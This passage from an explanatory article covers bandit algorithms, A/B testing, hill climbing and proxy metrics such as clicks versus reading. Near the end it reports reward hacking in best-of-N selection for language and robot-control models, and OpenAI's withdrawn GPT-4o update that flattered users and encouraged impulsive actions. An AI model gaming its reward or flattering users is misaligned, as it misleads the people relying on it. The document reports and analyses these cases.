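| LinUCB, a confidence-bound method that uses context | 4.14% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 4.98% |
| Greedy | 5.00% |
| Random choice | 31.95% |

Greedy choice did fairly well. Chapelle and Li think this may be because varied users and pages caused some exploration. Narrowing the posteriors reduces exploration. In a separate simulation, narrowing them often lowered average regret, but a few runs then had very large losses.

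Chapelle and Li's other test used news articles on Yahoo's front page. For a random fraction of visits over seven days in 2009, Yahoo had recommended an article chosen at random from a pool of about 20. They replayed each algorithm on the resulting 34 million recommendations, counting only the visits where its choice matched the article the user had seen. Thompson sampling and a confidence-bound method both did well when updated every 10 minutes, but Thompson sampling was significantly better than the other kinds of method when updates came once an hour.

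The delay matters because a confidence-bound method has no randomness. Until new data arrive, it makes the same choice for every visitor with the same context, and if that choice is poor, the whole batch sees it. Thompson sampling draws again for each visitor, so a batch contains a mixture. Chapelle and Li measured this in a simulation with ten options and a million choices:

| Choices between updates | Regret, confidence bounds | Regret, Thompson sampling |
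|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,145 | 9,105 |
| 32 | 28,148 | 9,451 |
| 1,000 | 226,220 | 59,256 |

### What the proofs guarantee

Chapelle and Li thought the method might be unpopular because it had so little theory behind it. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011) soon gave the first proof that the method's regret grows only logarithmically. For two options, the bound is a constant times (ln T/Δ + 1/Δ³), where Δ is the gap between them. With the headlines' gap of 0.01, the second term alone is a million clicks, so the bound guarantees nothing useful for one article.

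Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, then proved that for rewards of 0 or 1 the method matches the Lai and Robbins bound in the long run, settling a question open since 1933. The usual proof for confidence bounds relies on the best option's score rarely falling below its true average. Thompson sampling needs a different argument because about half of the best option's draws fall below its true average, even with plenty of data.

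*Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2012) gives another proof of the long-run result. The proof picks a threshold between the two true rates, such as 5.5% for the headlines. Let p be the probability that B's next draw is above the threshold. When A's draw is below 5.5%, B wins if its own draw is above 5.5%, and A can win only if B's draw is also below it. So in these cases A is at most (1 − p)/p times as likely as B to appear. If B has 4 clicks in 100 showings, p is about 34%, and A is at most about twice as likely as B to appear. Once A's draws have settled below the threshold, the site cannot neglect B for long, and every new showing of B helps to correct its estimate. As data on B accumulate, p approaches 1 and the ratio approaches zero.

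*Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (Sellke and Valiant, 2026) proves that Thompson sampling makes, on average, at most twice as many mistakes as any other policy, including those that plan ahead perfectly. A mistake is any choice other than the best option, however small the loss. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 produced the proof, which confirmed a conjecture previously proved only for two options.

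The headline example partly explains the factor of two. If there is a 19% chance that B is better, always showing A is wrong 19% of the time. Thompson sampling is wrong about 30% of the time, counting both the times it shows B when A is better and the times it shows A when B is better. For a single choice between two options, the ratio of these error rates can approach 2 but never exceed it. Sellke and Valiant's theorem extends this limit to any number of choices and options, provided that results for one option give no information about another and that the prior is correct, meaning it matches how often options of each quality occur.

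The standard method assumes that click rates stay fixed, so it would be slow to respond to a rise in A's rate. Russo and colleagues describe a simple change that makes old data count for less. At each step, the site moves every option's counts a small fraction of the way back towards the prior, then adds the new result. A headline that nobody has seen for a long time therefore returns to its starting distribution, and visitors start seeing it again at a rate that depends on the prior.

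### When the prior assumes a 50% success rate

A Beta(1, 1) prior treats every click rate as equally likely, so its mean is 50%. If headline A has a well-established click rate of 5% and the site adds a new headline with this prior, the new headline's draws will exceed 5% about 95% of the time. It will therefore get about 95% of the traffic until the site processes some data on it.

If the site updates after every visitor, the problem is brief. Only a few hundred of the next 10,000 visitors would see a new headline with a 1% click rate. But if the site updates only after all 10,000, about 9,500 of them would see the poor headline, and the site would lose 380 clicks. Randomising helps with delayed updates when the posteriors are reasonable, as in Yahoo's tests, but it gives little protection when nearly every draw favours the same option.

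Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems*, studied this problem at the gaming platform Roblox. An algorithm there chooses the thumbnail image that represents each game, and its data arrive three to seven hours late. Their method sets the prior for a new thumbnail so that

P(new option's draw > incumbent's draw) = ε

where ε is the share of traffic the company wants the new option to have at the start. If the incumbent has had n showings, the new option's prior is Beta(nrq, nr(1 − q)). The company chooses r, which sets the weight of the prior relative to the incumbent's data, and a quadratic equation gives the mean q that satisfies the condition.

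Suppose an incumbent headline has a 5% click rate over 10,000 showings. With an r of 0.01 and an ε of 10%, q is about 2.8%, so the new headline starts as if it had already had 2.8 clicks in 100 showings. About 1,000 of the next 10,000 visitors see it. If its true rate is 1%, the site loses 40 clicks instead of 380.

But if the new headline is good, with a true rate of 6%, the flat prior gains 95 clicks in the first batch, while the cautious prior gains only 10. Over that batch, the flat prior is better only if 6% headlines are more than four times as common as 1% headlines.

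The simulation by Zhao and colleagues had five options with success rates of 5% to 9%, and ten batches of 10,000 choices. At the fifth batch they added a new option with a success rate of 1%. The best version of their method earned a total reward of 8,798, compared with 8,034 for the flat prior. Nearly all of this difference comes from a single batch. Draws from the flat prior exceed 9% about 91% of the time, so the new option would be chosen about 9,100 times before the first update, lowering the total reward by 728.

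The comparison favours a cautious prior because the new option was deliberately poor. A simpler method, which forced 3% of one batch to the new option and then returned to ordinary Thompson sampling, did about as well. It earned 8,762, well within the margin of error. The simulation is good evidence against the flat prior, but it doesn't show that companies need the quadratic equation.

Roblox then ran a 20-day live test, assigning whole games to different methods. In the control group, adding a thumbnail erased the history of all the game's thumbnails and restarted each at Beta(1, 1). The other two groups kept the history and used the new prior, with an r of 0.1. "Regretted impressions" are showings of any thumbnail other than the eventual winner, and a qualified play-through is a showing that leads to a play session above a minimum length:

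| Group | Change in qualified play-through rate | Regretted impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Control | – | 64.1% |
| New prior, ε = 3% | +0.20% | 52.1% |
| New prior, ε = 10% | +0.19% | 50.6% |

The gains in play-throughs were small but statistically significant, and with an ε of 10%, regretted impressions fell by 21% relative to the control group. However, the test also stopped erasing what the system had learned about the old thumbnails. Some of the improvement must come from that change, and the results don't show how much.

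New thumbnails became the winner about 72% of the time with either value of ε, so they were usually much better than the simulation's poor option. Zhao and colleagues conclude that 3% is enough to find good thumbnails. They don't report how often new thumbnails won in the control group, so the flat prior may have found more good ones. Roblox adopted 10%, partly because game developers could barely see a 3% share on their dashboards and thought the system was hardly testing their new thumbnails.

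### When a trained model does better

A better prior can limit the traffic a new option gets, but the algorithm still has to learn about each option separately, which is a serious handicap when there are far more options than data. Airbnb, for example, has nearly a billion listing photos, and over 90% have never been a cover photo. *OptiCover* (Guy, Uguroglu and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's system for choosing each home's cover photo.

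Guy and colleagues compared Thompson sampling with a model that predicts a photo's click rate from the image itself. Thompson sampling kept a separate Beta posterior for each photo, starting with eight weeks of earlier data and updating once a day. The photos chosen by the model had a higher click rate throughout the 18-day test, although the gap roughly halved by the end. They attribute Thompson sampling's slow start to sparse, noisy clicks and delayed feedback. Given this trend, Thompson sampling might eventually have caught up, but by then hosts would have uploaded millions of new photos.

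Airbnb therefore shows most visitors the photo that the model ranks highest, which is greedy choice. But the model learned what kinds of image attract clicks from random trials. During five weeks of data collection, the system chose at random among a home's eligible photos 10% of the time, which allowed fair comparisons between them. Without these trials, the model would have had to learn mostly from covers that hosts had picked, often while also changing the price or description. The test therefore supports sharing information between options, and gives no reason to stop exploring.

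Thompson sampling can also share information between options. It can draw the weights of a model that predicts click rates for all the options, instead of drawing a rate for each one separately. Chapelle and Li's advertising version did this, and a video platform has since done it with a neural network. Scott simulated the benefit for 120 page designs that combined four features, such as font and background colour. Treating the designs as unrelated lost an average of 745 successes over 10,000 visitors, while drawing the weights of a model with 11 parameters lost 166. The simulated success rates followed the same kind of model, so the gain on a real site would probably be smaller.

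### Why the averages come out too low

Thompson sampling also makes its data harder to interpret, because the hot stove effect applies to any method that tries options less often after a bad start. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves that this effect lowers the expected average recorded for every option under a broad class of algorithms that favour whatever has done well so far.

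A three-trial example shows the size of the effect. Two options each succeed 50% of the time. An experimenter tries both once, then gives a third trial to the one with the better result, or to either at random after a tie. The four possible pairs of first results are equally likely:

| First results (option 1, option 2) | Option 1's expected average after the third trial |
|---|---|
| Success, failure | 0.75 |
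| Failure, success | 0 |
| Success, success | 0.875 |
| Failure, failure | 0.125 |

The overall expectation is 0.4375, although option 1's true rate is 0.5. By symmetry, option 2's average is too low by the same amount.

The bias can also go the other way. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that favouring successful options lowers the averages, but stopping the experiment when an option looks good, or reporting only the best-looking option, raises them. If the experimenter in the example reports only the higher of the two averages, its expected value is 0.6875. So a company that announces a winning headline's click rate may be overstating it, even if the algorithm made each headline's average too low.

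The same problem can affect comparisons between sets of options. Guy and colleagues estimated that expanding the pool of hosts' current cover photos by about half raised the click rate of the best available photo by 38%. Some of that increase may be luck, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to rise as more are added, even if the new photos are no better than the old ones.

The site can avoid the bias by dividing each reward by the probability of the choice, as analysts do when they use logs to evaluate other policies. It can estimate these probabilities by repeating the random draws many times and counting how often each headline wins. But the estimate for B becomes very unstable when B rarely wins the draw. A company that needs accurate figures for every option can instead show randomly chosen options to a small, fixed share of visitors and calculate the averages from those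 visits alone.

### Finding the best option faster

Thompson sampling earns clicks by sending more visitors to the options that seem better, but this also makes it slow to confirm a winner. Once B has 99% of the traffic, showing A another 1,000 times takes about 100,000 visitors. *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (2024) notes that the method can therefore perform poorly when the length of the experiment matters.

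Top-two Thompson sampling, from *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best Arm Identification* (2016), adds one step:

1. Draw a rate for each option as usual, and call the option with the highest draw the leader.
2. With probability β, usually one half, try the leader.
3. Otherwise, repeat the draws until a different option comes out highest, and try that challenger.

With two headlines and a β of one half, each gets exactly half the traffic, so A's extra 1,000 showings take only 2,000 visitors. With more options, the method differs from an even split because the challenger is usually an option with a real chance of being the best. In Russo and colleagues' example, the option with 600 successes in 1,000 and the barely tested option would each get about half the trials, while the option with 400 successes would still get almost none.

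Jourdan, Degenne and colleagues (2022), in *Top Two Algorithms Revisited*, extended the theory to any rewards with known upper and lower limits. They also found that the leader can be the option with the best average so far, instead of one chosen by a random draw. The exploration then comes from testing challengers.

Top-two sampling suits problems where only the final decision matters. *Bayesian Best-Arm Identification for Selecting Influenza Mitigation Strategies* (2017) uses it to compare responses to a pandemic in computer simulations, where testing a bad strategy wastes computing time but harms nobody. On a live news site with two headlines, it loses as many clicks as showing each headline equally often, so the site would have to switch to the winner once the evidence was strong enough.

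## Why do repeated A/B tests settle on a nearby peak?

Bandit algorithms choose only among the options that people supply. On many websites, those options are small changes to an existing page, which a team tests one at a time:

1. Change one element of the current page, such as its headline.
2. Run an A/B test of the changed page against the current one.
3. Keep whichever page does better, then return to step 1 with another element.

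This procedure is hill climbing. It stops at a local optimum, where every available single change makes the page worse. In the following invented example, a page sells holidays, and its conversion rate is the share of visitors who book:

| Page | Conversion rate |
|---|---|
| Current headline, current picture | 5.0% |
| New headline, current picture | 4.6% |
| Current headline, new picture | 4.7% |
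| New headline, new picture | 6.0% |

The current headline and picture advertise low prices, while the new ones advertise quiet beaches. Either new element looks out of place next to an old one. The team tests the new headline and discards it when it loses, and then the new picture loses too. Testing them in the other order ends the same way, so the team keeps the 5.0% page and never tries the 6.0% page, which has both new elements.

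If the two effects added up, the page with both changes would convert at 5.0 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 4.3%. Its real rate is 6.0%, and statisticians call the difference of 1.7 percentage points an interaction. An interaction traps the team only if each change lowers the conversion rate when tested alone. If the new headline alone had converted at 5.1%, the team would have kept it, and adding the new picture would then have raised the rate to 6.0%.

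Larger tests make the trap harder to escape. Suppose the team always ships the version with the higher average. With 1,000 visitors per version, the new headline wins by luck about a third of the time, and the team can then discover that the new picture helps. With 10,000 visitors per version, the headline wins about 9% of the time, and with 100,000 it almost never wins. But small tests are a poor remedy, because they also lead the team to ship bad changes that don't make later improvements possible.

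Testing all four pages would solve the problem here. But a page with ten elements, each with two versions, has 1,024 combinations. Giving each combination the 8,150 visitors of a standard test would take 8.3 million visitors.

### Learning about pairs of changes

Hill, Nassif and colleagues (2017), in *An Efficient Bandit Algorithm for Realtime Multivariate Optimization*, searched such combinations at Amazon. They model the probability of a purchase as

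Φ(W₀ + Σ Wᵢ + Σ Wᵢⱼ)

W₀ is a starting value, Wᵢ is the weight of the version chosen for element i, and Wᵢⱼ is an extra weight for the versions chosen for elements i and j together. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the total into a probability.

For the holiday page, W₀ is −1.645, which gives 5.0%. The new headline subtracts 0.040 and the new picture subtracts 0.030, but combining them also adds 0.160. The total with both changes is −1.555, which gives 6.0%.

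With ten elements in two versions each, a model needs 56 weights (one starting value, ten for the elements and 45 for the pairs) instead of 1,024 separate conversion rates. This assumes that combinations of three or more elements have no further effect.

For each visitor, the algorithm draws these weights by Thompson sampling and looks for the layout with the highest total. If few visitors have seen the new headline with the new picture, the weight for that pair is very uncertain, so the draw is sometimes high. The algorithm then shows both changes together, even though each did badly alone.

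A website may have only tens of milliseconds to choose a layout, which is too little time to score thousands of them, so Hill and colleagues use hill climbing. Their algorithm starts from a random layout, picks a random element, scores every version of it with the rest of the page unchanged, and keeps the best. It repeats this until no single change raises the score. The model calculates the scores, so the search takes computing time but doesn't require testing layouts on visitors.

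A simulation with three elements and eight versions of each had 512 possible layouts. A climb scored about 42 of them before stopping and reached the best layout 35% of the time. Even so, the layouts where climbs stopped had success rates averaging 3.3 percentage points below the best, compared with 11.2 points for a random layout.

Restarting from other random layouts improves the odds of finding the best one. Five independent climbs all miss it with probability 0.65⁵ = 0.116, so at least one finds it 88% of the time. Hill and colleagues give this figure as over 90%, but that would take six climbs. Five climbs score at most about 210 layouts, or 41% of the total.

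A team running live A/B tests can't restart so easily, because it would have to build a different page and improve it through its own series of tests before comparing it with the current one.

Modelling interactions helps only if they exist. In the simulations, a model without pair weights learned quickly but kept losing reward when interactions were strong. When there were no interactions, it did better than the model with pair weights, which had more weights to learn.

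Hill and colleagues then ran a live test on a message that promoted an Amazon service. It had five elements and 48 possible layouts. For 12 days, they split desktop visitors evenly among three methods:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| A separate bandit for each element | Settled on a layout in 3 days |
| The model with pair weights | Settled on the same layout in 9 days |
| One bandit with 48 unrelated options | Barely settled at all |

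The winning layout's purchase rate was 21% higher than the median layout's and 44% higher than the worst layout's. Layout mattered, but considering each element separately would still have found the best one. Interactions between pairs of elements were not statistically significant, and in the model fitted to these data, a single hill climb reached the best layout 94% of the time.

A later test of 32 layouts on mobile phones did find significant interactions between pairs of changes. These don't prove there was a trap, because a first step can win even when two changes interact, as with the headline at 5.1%.

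### Which ideas get a test?

A team can also miss a better page only one small change away, because nobody tests that change. In 2012, an employee working on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, proposed a different way to display advert headlines. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) reports that the change needed only a few days of an engineer's time, but managers gave it a low priority among hundreds of other ideas.

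The change went untested for more than six months. When an engineer tested it, it raised revenue by 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, without harming the main measures of user experience. At that rate, each month of delay cost over $8 million.

The managers had in effect made a greedy choice about which ideas to test.

Such estimates are often poor. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) lists the share of tested ideas that companies believe were real improvements: 33% at Microsoft, 15% at Bing, 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% for Airbnb's search. These figures are rough because companies count successes differently, but the people working there presumably expected far more of the ideas to work.

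A low success rate among tested ideas doesn't prove that ideas rejected before testing are just as good. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) provides some direct evidence on this from one area of Bing, where people rate each new idea's search results before any live test. About 20% of the ideas that engineers develop fail this review and never reach users. A preliminary analysis suggested that the ratings did little to predict live results, so the rejected ideas may be about as good as those that were tested.

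### Many small tests or a few large ones?

Testing more ideas leaves fewer users for each test. Azevedo and colleagues model a company that divides a fixed number of users among its ideas. Each idea changes the company's metric by an unknown amount, and the company ships an idea if, after the test, its expected effect is positive. The best size for a test depends on how common very large effects are.

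They measure this with a tail coefficient, α. When x is very large, the chance that an effect exceeds x is proportional to x^(−α). If α is 3, effects twice as large are 8 times as rare, but if α is 1.15, only 2.2 times as rare.

Their informal argument considers a company that ships only ideas with very large measured effects, at least five standard errors above average. A standard error is the typical size of a test's random error, and it equals σ/√n for a test with n users, where σ measures how much the results vary between users. The company will almost certainly catch every idea whose true effect is more than seven standard errors above average. Its expected gain from testing one idea is therefore roughly proportional to

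∫ x · x^(−α−1) dx, from x = 7σ/√n to infinity

which is proportional to n^((α−1)/2). For small tests, this gives:

| α | Gain from one idea if its test has four times as many users | Total gain if those users instead test four ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 1.11 times as large | 3.6 times that of the one large test |
| 3 | 4 times as large | The same as the one large test |
| 4 | 8 times as large | Half that of the one large test |

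Many small tests are better when α is below 3, because small tests can detect the largest effects, which provide most of the gain. When α is above 3, a few large tests are better, at least when users are scarce.

Azevedo and colleagues estimated α from almost 1,500 Bing experiments, which averaged about 20 million users each. For their main metric, the share of searches in which users found what they wanted, α was 1.15, well below 3. The largest measured gain was 24 standard deviations above the mean, which practically never happens with a normal distribution. They estimated that a test with 1 million users captures 75% of the value of one with 20 million, and that testing 20% more ideas on the same total number of users would raise the overall gain by about 18%.

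The value of α depends on the metric. It was between 0.84 and 1.32 for three other short-term metrics, but about 4 for two long-term measures of engagement, which favours larger tests. Bing's engineers consider the long-term measures more important, although few changes move them enough to detect. Azevedo and colleagues warn against applying Bing's results to smaller or newer products.

Their model assumes that the effects of different ideas add up. A company following it would test the new holiday headline and the new picture separately and reject both, no matter how many other ideas it tested. Running more tests makes it easier to find an overlooked improvement like Bing's, but it helps a team leave a local peak only if some tests change several elements together.

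Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, also recommend running more, smaller tests at Netflix, even though they assume a normal distribution, which has thin tails. Under that assumption, a tiny test is almost useless because its result is too noisy to outweigh the belief that most ideas don't help. As a test grows, its expected gain per user rises and then falls. The best plan is to run as many tests as the users and ideas allow, each at the size where that gain is highest.

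Netflix tests typically have several million users. For one group of tests with 250 million users available, the best number of tests was several orders of magnitude higher than in current practice.

They also recommend a much looser threshold for shipping. In an invented example, ideas have true effects that average −0.1 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and a test has a standard error of 0.25 points. The company gains most by shipping every idea whose measured effect is above

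0.1 × 0.25² / 0.5² = 0.025 points

A one-sided significance test at the 5% level would require 0.41 points. The lower threshold corresponds to a p-value of 0.46, so an idea with no effect would pass 46% of the time. The best p-value threshold for the Netflix tests was also closer to 0.5 than to 0.05. In some of the simulations, using 0.05 lost nearly 80% of the possible gain.

These results assume that testing and shipping cost nothing. The average idea has a slightly negative effect, and a threshold of 0.05 would be right if shipping an idea cost about nine times the size of that effect. Sudijono and colleagues equate that cost roughly to a year's work by several engineers or data scientists, which is realistic for some ideas but not for others. When they added a fixed cost for each test, the best number of tests was still at least several times the number currently run.

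The recommendation also depends on the extra ideas being as good as the existing ones. If the company can ship only one idea, such as one headline for an article, far fewer tests are best. Each small test is noisy, so with many candidates the apparent winner may have won by chance.

### The risk of false winners

Kohavi and colleagues argue that small tests are untrustworthy because so few ideas work. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, and 100 of them are real improvements. At the usual significance level, about 22 or 23 of the other 900 will look like improvements by chance. If the tests are large enough to detect 80 of the real improvements, 22% of the apparent winners are false. If the tests are smaller and detect only 20, 53% are false.

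Small tests also exaggerate the effects they find. In one published test of 919 visits, changing square page elements to rounded ones raised the click rate by 55%. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, repeated the comparison on three websites with roughly two to three million users each and found increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant.

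A company can use small tests safely only if it discounts their results heavily. If the true effects of design changes typically vary by about 1% around zero, the best estimate after the original test would have been a gain of less than 0.1%. Shipping rounded buttons on that basis would have been reasonable, since they cost little and probably do no harm, but it would not have been reasonable to expect 55% more clicks.

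Sudijono and colleagues likewise argue that the false winners let through by looser thresholds do little damage when shipped, because most have small effects. The greater danger is that a company develops further ideas from a false discovery. They suggest shipping whatever has a positive expected value but building only on results with stronger evidence. Few researchers have studied how much false winners harm later innovation.

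### How far small steps can go

Hill climbing can produce large gains before it reaches a peak. At Airbnb, 250 tests on search over a year and a half raised the conversion rate by 6%, although the average successful change added only 0.3%. At Bing, dozens of revenue-related changes each month have together raised revenue per search by 10% to 25% a year. Products that keep improving at this rate have evidently not reached a peak yet.

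Testing doesn't seem to stop young companies from trying new things. In *Experimentation and Startup Performance*, Koning, Hasan and Chatterji (2019) studied a large sample of high-technology start-ups. Those that adopted A/B testing gained page views and introduced more new product features. Younger adopters failed faster, while older ones were more likely to grow large.

This is some evidence against the worry that A/B testing confines companies to minor improvements. But the start-ups chose whether to adopt it, so other changes at those companies may explain part of the difference. A count of new features also doesn't measure how much they differed from the existing product.

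A complete redesign is one way to leave a local peak, but large changes often disappoint too. Microsoft spent more than $25 million adding Facebook and Twitter content to Bing's results page, but Kohavi and Thomke report that engagement and revenue hardly changed.

A redesign also has to compete with a page the company has already tuned. Suppose a page started at a 5.0% conversion rate, and 20 successful changes, each a relative gain of 0.3%, have raised it to 5.3%. A new design that starts at 5.2% loses the A/B test, although similar tuning might bring it to 5.5%. The company could avoid this mistake by showing the new design to a small share of visitors and improving it there before the final comparison.

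### Agents that choose the next test

Language-model agents have begun to choose successive A/B tests themselves. Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A/B Agent*, describe one that works on product recommendations at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. It repeats these steps:

1. Search the records of past experiments for strategies that suit the current goal.
2. Propose a strategy with specific settings. People check it for risks to the system but don't edit it.
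3. Test the strategy on 10% of the traffic.
4. Compare the result with the version it came from and with other variations of that version, then choose the next test.

The agent scores each version by adding the gains in its main metrics, giving less weight to uncertain gains, and subtracting a penalty for any fall in other metrics, such as watch time. If a line of tests looks promising, the agent tries nearby settings, which is ordinary hill climbing. If the gains level off or the other metrics worsen, it searches the records for a different strategy and continues from there. Jiang and colleagues describe no numerical threshold for this switch, so it appears to depend on the language model's judgement.

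The replacement can come from a different part of the app. In two of the three areas studied, about half of the agent's proposals drew on experiments from another area. The agent can therefore make larger jumps than a team that adjusts one setting at a time, but it still starts from strategies the company has already tried.

In a live trial, the agent tested five strategies in eight days. The last one raised the value of goods sold by 4.8% relative to a control group, while human experts reached 2.7% after ten rounds over 14 days. The agent was faster, but the difference between the two gains could be due to chance, because the confidence intervals overlap (2.4% to 7.3% for the agent and −0.2% to 5.6% for the experts). The agent's final strategy increased the number of orders by 1.1%, less than the 2.3% increase from the experts' strategy.

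The measured gain in sales rose with each of the agent's five strategies, so the trial contains no example of the agent accepting a worse version on the way to a better one. To reach the best holiday page, the agent would have to propose the new headline and picture together, or keep one of them after it lost its test.

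## What goes wrong when the click is not the real goal?

The methods described so far try to increase whatever reward the system records, but for a publisher that wants people to read its articles, clicks are only a proxy for reading. Among the headlines the site has tested, more clicks may mean more reading, but that may not hold for more extreme headlines. Some changes also lower clicks during a test and bring benefits only later, and exploring more thoroughly fixes neither problem.

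### Searching past the point where the proxy works

Suppose the publisher wants visitors to finish the article, and its writers produce four kinds of headline:

| Headline | Click rate | Share of clickers who finish | Finished articles per 1,000 visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5% | 60% | 30 |
| Specific | 6% | 60% | 36 |
| Vivid | 7% | 55% | 38.5 |
| Misleading | 10% | 20% | 20 |

The misleading headline gets the most clicks and the fewest finished articles. Among the first three kinds, those with more clicks also have more finished articles, so a site that had tested only these would have good evidence for using clicks as its measure.

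Suppose also that 2% of the headlines are misleading and the rest are evenly divided among the other three kinds. The site tests several at random, measures their click rates perfectly, and shows everyone the one with the highest rate. The average results are:

| Headlines tested | Winner's click rate | Finished articles per 1,000 visitors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1% | 34.5 |
| 4 | 7.0% | 36.5 |
| 10 | 7.5% | 35.1 |
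| 50 | 8.9% | 26.7 |
| 200 | 9.9% | 20.3 |

Testing four headlines serves readers better than picking one at random, but testing 50 serves them much worse. With 200, the site almost always finds a misleading headline and uses it. The tests are accurate in all three cases, and a better bandit algorithm would only find the misleading headline while losing fewer clicks.

Language models can show the same pattern when a program generates N answers to a question and keeps the one that a scoring model rates highest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking as true quality rising at first, then falling, as the program optimises harder. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that control robots. With more candidate actions to choose from, the program increasingly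 picked actions that the scoring model had overrated. Choosing at random among several high-scoring actions helped a little, raising the share of tasks completed safely from 48.7% to 53.0% in one setting.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers, whereas a confidence bound raises them. Raising them makes sense for UCB1 because showing an overrated headline produces real clicks that correct the estimate. A fixed scoring model isn't corrected when an answer it overrates is chosen, so lowering the scores makes sense there.

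### A false peak

Suppose a site gets 5,000 clicks a week from a group of regular users. With a new menu, they would make 4,600 clicks in the first week, 4,800 in the second, 5,000 in the third, and 5,200 a week once they had learned where everything was.

A site rejects a new menu because it gets 9,400 clicks in a two-week test, compared with 10,000 for the old menu. If the site had kept the new menu, it would have made up the lost clicks by the end of week six and been 9,200 clicks ahead after a year. The old menu is a false peak that looks best only because the site stops measuring after two weeks.

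Changes that alter users' trust can have the same effect. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes YouTube's decision to rank videos lower if it classed them as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

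They also describe a Facebook experiment that went the other way. For a random group of users, the company removed some quality measures from its ranking formula, including those that penalised clickbait. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users.

### Worse search results, more revenue

A proxy can rise sharply while the product gets worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that when a bug in a Bing experiment gave users very poor search results, queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Users had to search again to find what they wanted, and the adverts looked more relevant next to the poor results.

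Bing's managers wanted a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so by these short-term measures the bug was a great success. Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries in a month into three parts:

queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

In an A/B test, the company decides how many users see each version, so that number can't show whether a version attracts people. More queries per session may only mean that people are struggling. More sessions per user is a better sign, because satisfied users come back.

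Suppose a user has ten sessions a month with two queries in each, or 20 queries. If worse results raise this to 2.2 queries per session, the total rises to 22. But if the user then comes back only nine times a month, the total falls to 19.8. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bing later found a similar pattern when it deliberately made its results less relevant. Users put more effort into rewording their queries, but gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

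Kohavi and colleagues recommend increasing revenue only where this doesn't reduce measures such as sessions per user, which are then called guardrail metrics. Sessions per user would have revealed the Bing bug only if the test was large enough to detect fewer return visits, and it is hard to measure precisely. Over 31 days, the margin of error in its percentage change hardly shrank, because differences between users grew as the test went on. A team that wants a more sensitive guardrail therefore has to include more users each day rather than run the test for longer.

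### How users learn to ignore adverts

Showing more adverts usually earns more at first. But if the adverts are poor, users learn to ignore them, which researchers at Google call ads blindness. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain how they separated this learning from the immediate effect of having more adverts on the page:

1. Show one group of users the changed page for about three months, while another group sees the usual page.
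2. Then show both groups the same page.
3. Compare how often they click on adverts. Any remaining difference must come from what the groups saw earlier.

This design gives no results until the changed page has run for months. To follow users' learning as it happens, Google added a group that it picked anew each day from users who normally saw the usual page. Each day, this group and the long-term group saw the same changed page, but only the long-term group had had time to get used to it.

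A bandit algorithm that picks a version at random on every visit can't make this comparison. Each user sees a mixture of versions, so if a poor advert makes someone less likely to click next week, the algorithm counts the loss against whichever version that person sees then. Thompson sampling could therefore favour the advert that caused the loss, however well it explores. To avoid this, the site has to keep each user on one version long enough to see how their behaviour changes.

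Google's studies found that users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, quickly at first and then more slowly. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) attributes the change to the quality of the adverts users had seen or clicked on, including the pages the adverts led to. Google halved the number of adverts on its mobile search pages over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business.

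A test at the advertising company Perion shows how a gain in revenue can turn into a loss. The company added display adverts to a search homepage and assigned nearly 100,000 users to each version. Schamroth, Gat Kahlon and colleagues (2019), in *Early Detection of Long Term Evaluation Criteria in Online Controlled Experiments*, give the total revenue per user:

| Days since the start | With adverts | Without adverts | Difference |
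|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | $0.278 | $0.272 | +2.2% |
| 28 | $0.397 | $0.394 | +0.8% |
| 60 | $0.483 | $0.488 | −1.0% |
| 90 | $0.538 | $0.549 | −2.0% |

After two weeks, Perion declared the adverts the winner and began adding them to the homepage. It found the reversal only because it had kept each original group on its own version. The totals understate the later damage because they include the early gain. Between days 60 and 90, users with adverts brought in 5.5 cents each, about 10% less than the 6.1 cents from users without them.

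### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was too agreeable, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down often means something has gone wrong, but users may also prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. On the holiday page, by contrast,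 two changes each lowered bookings alone but raised them together.

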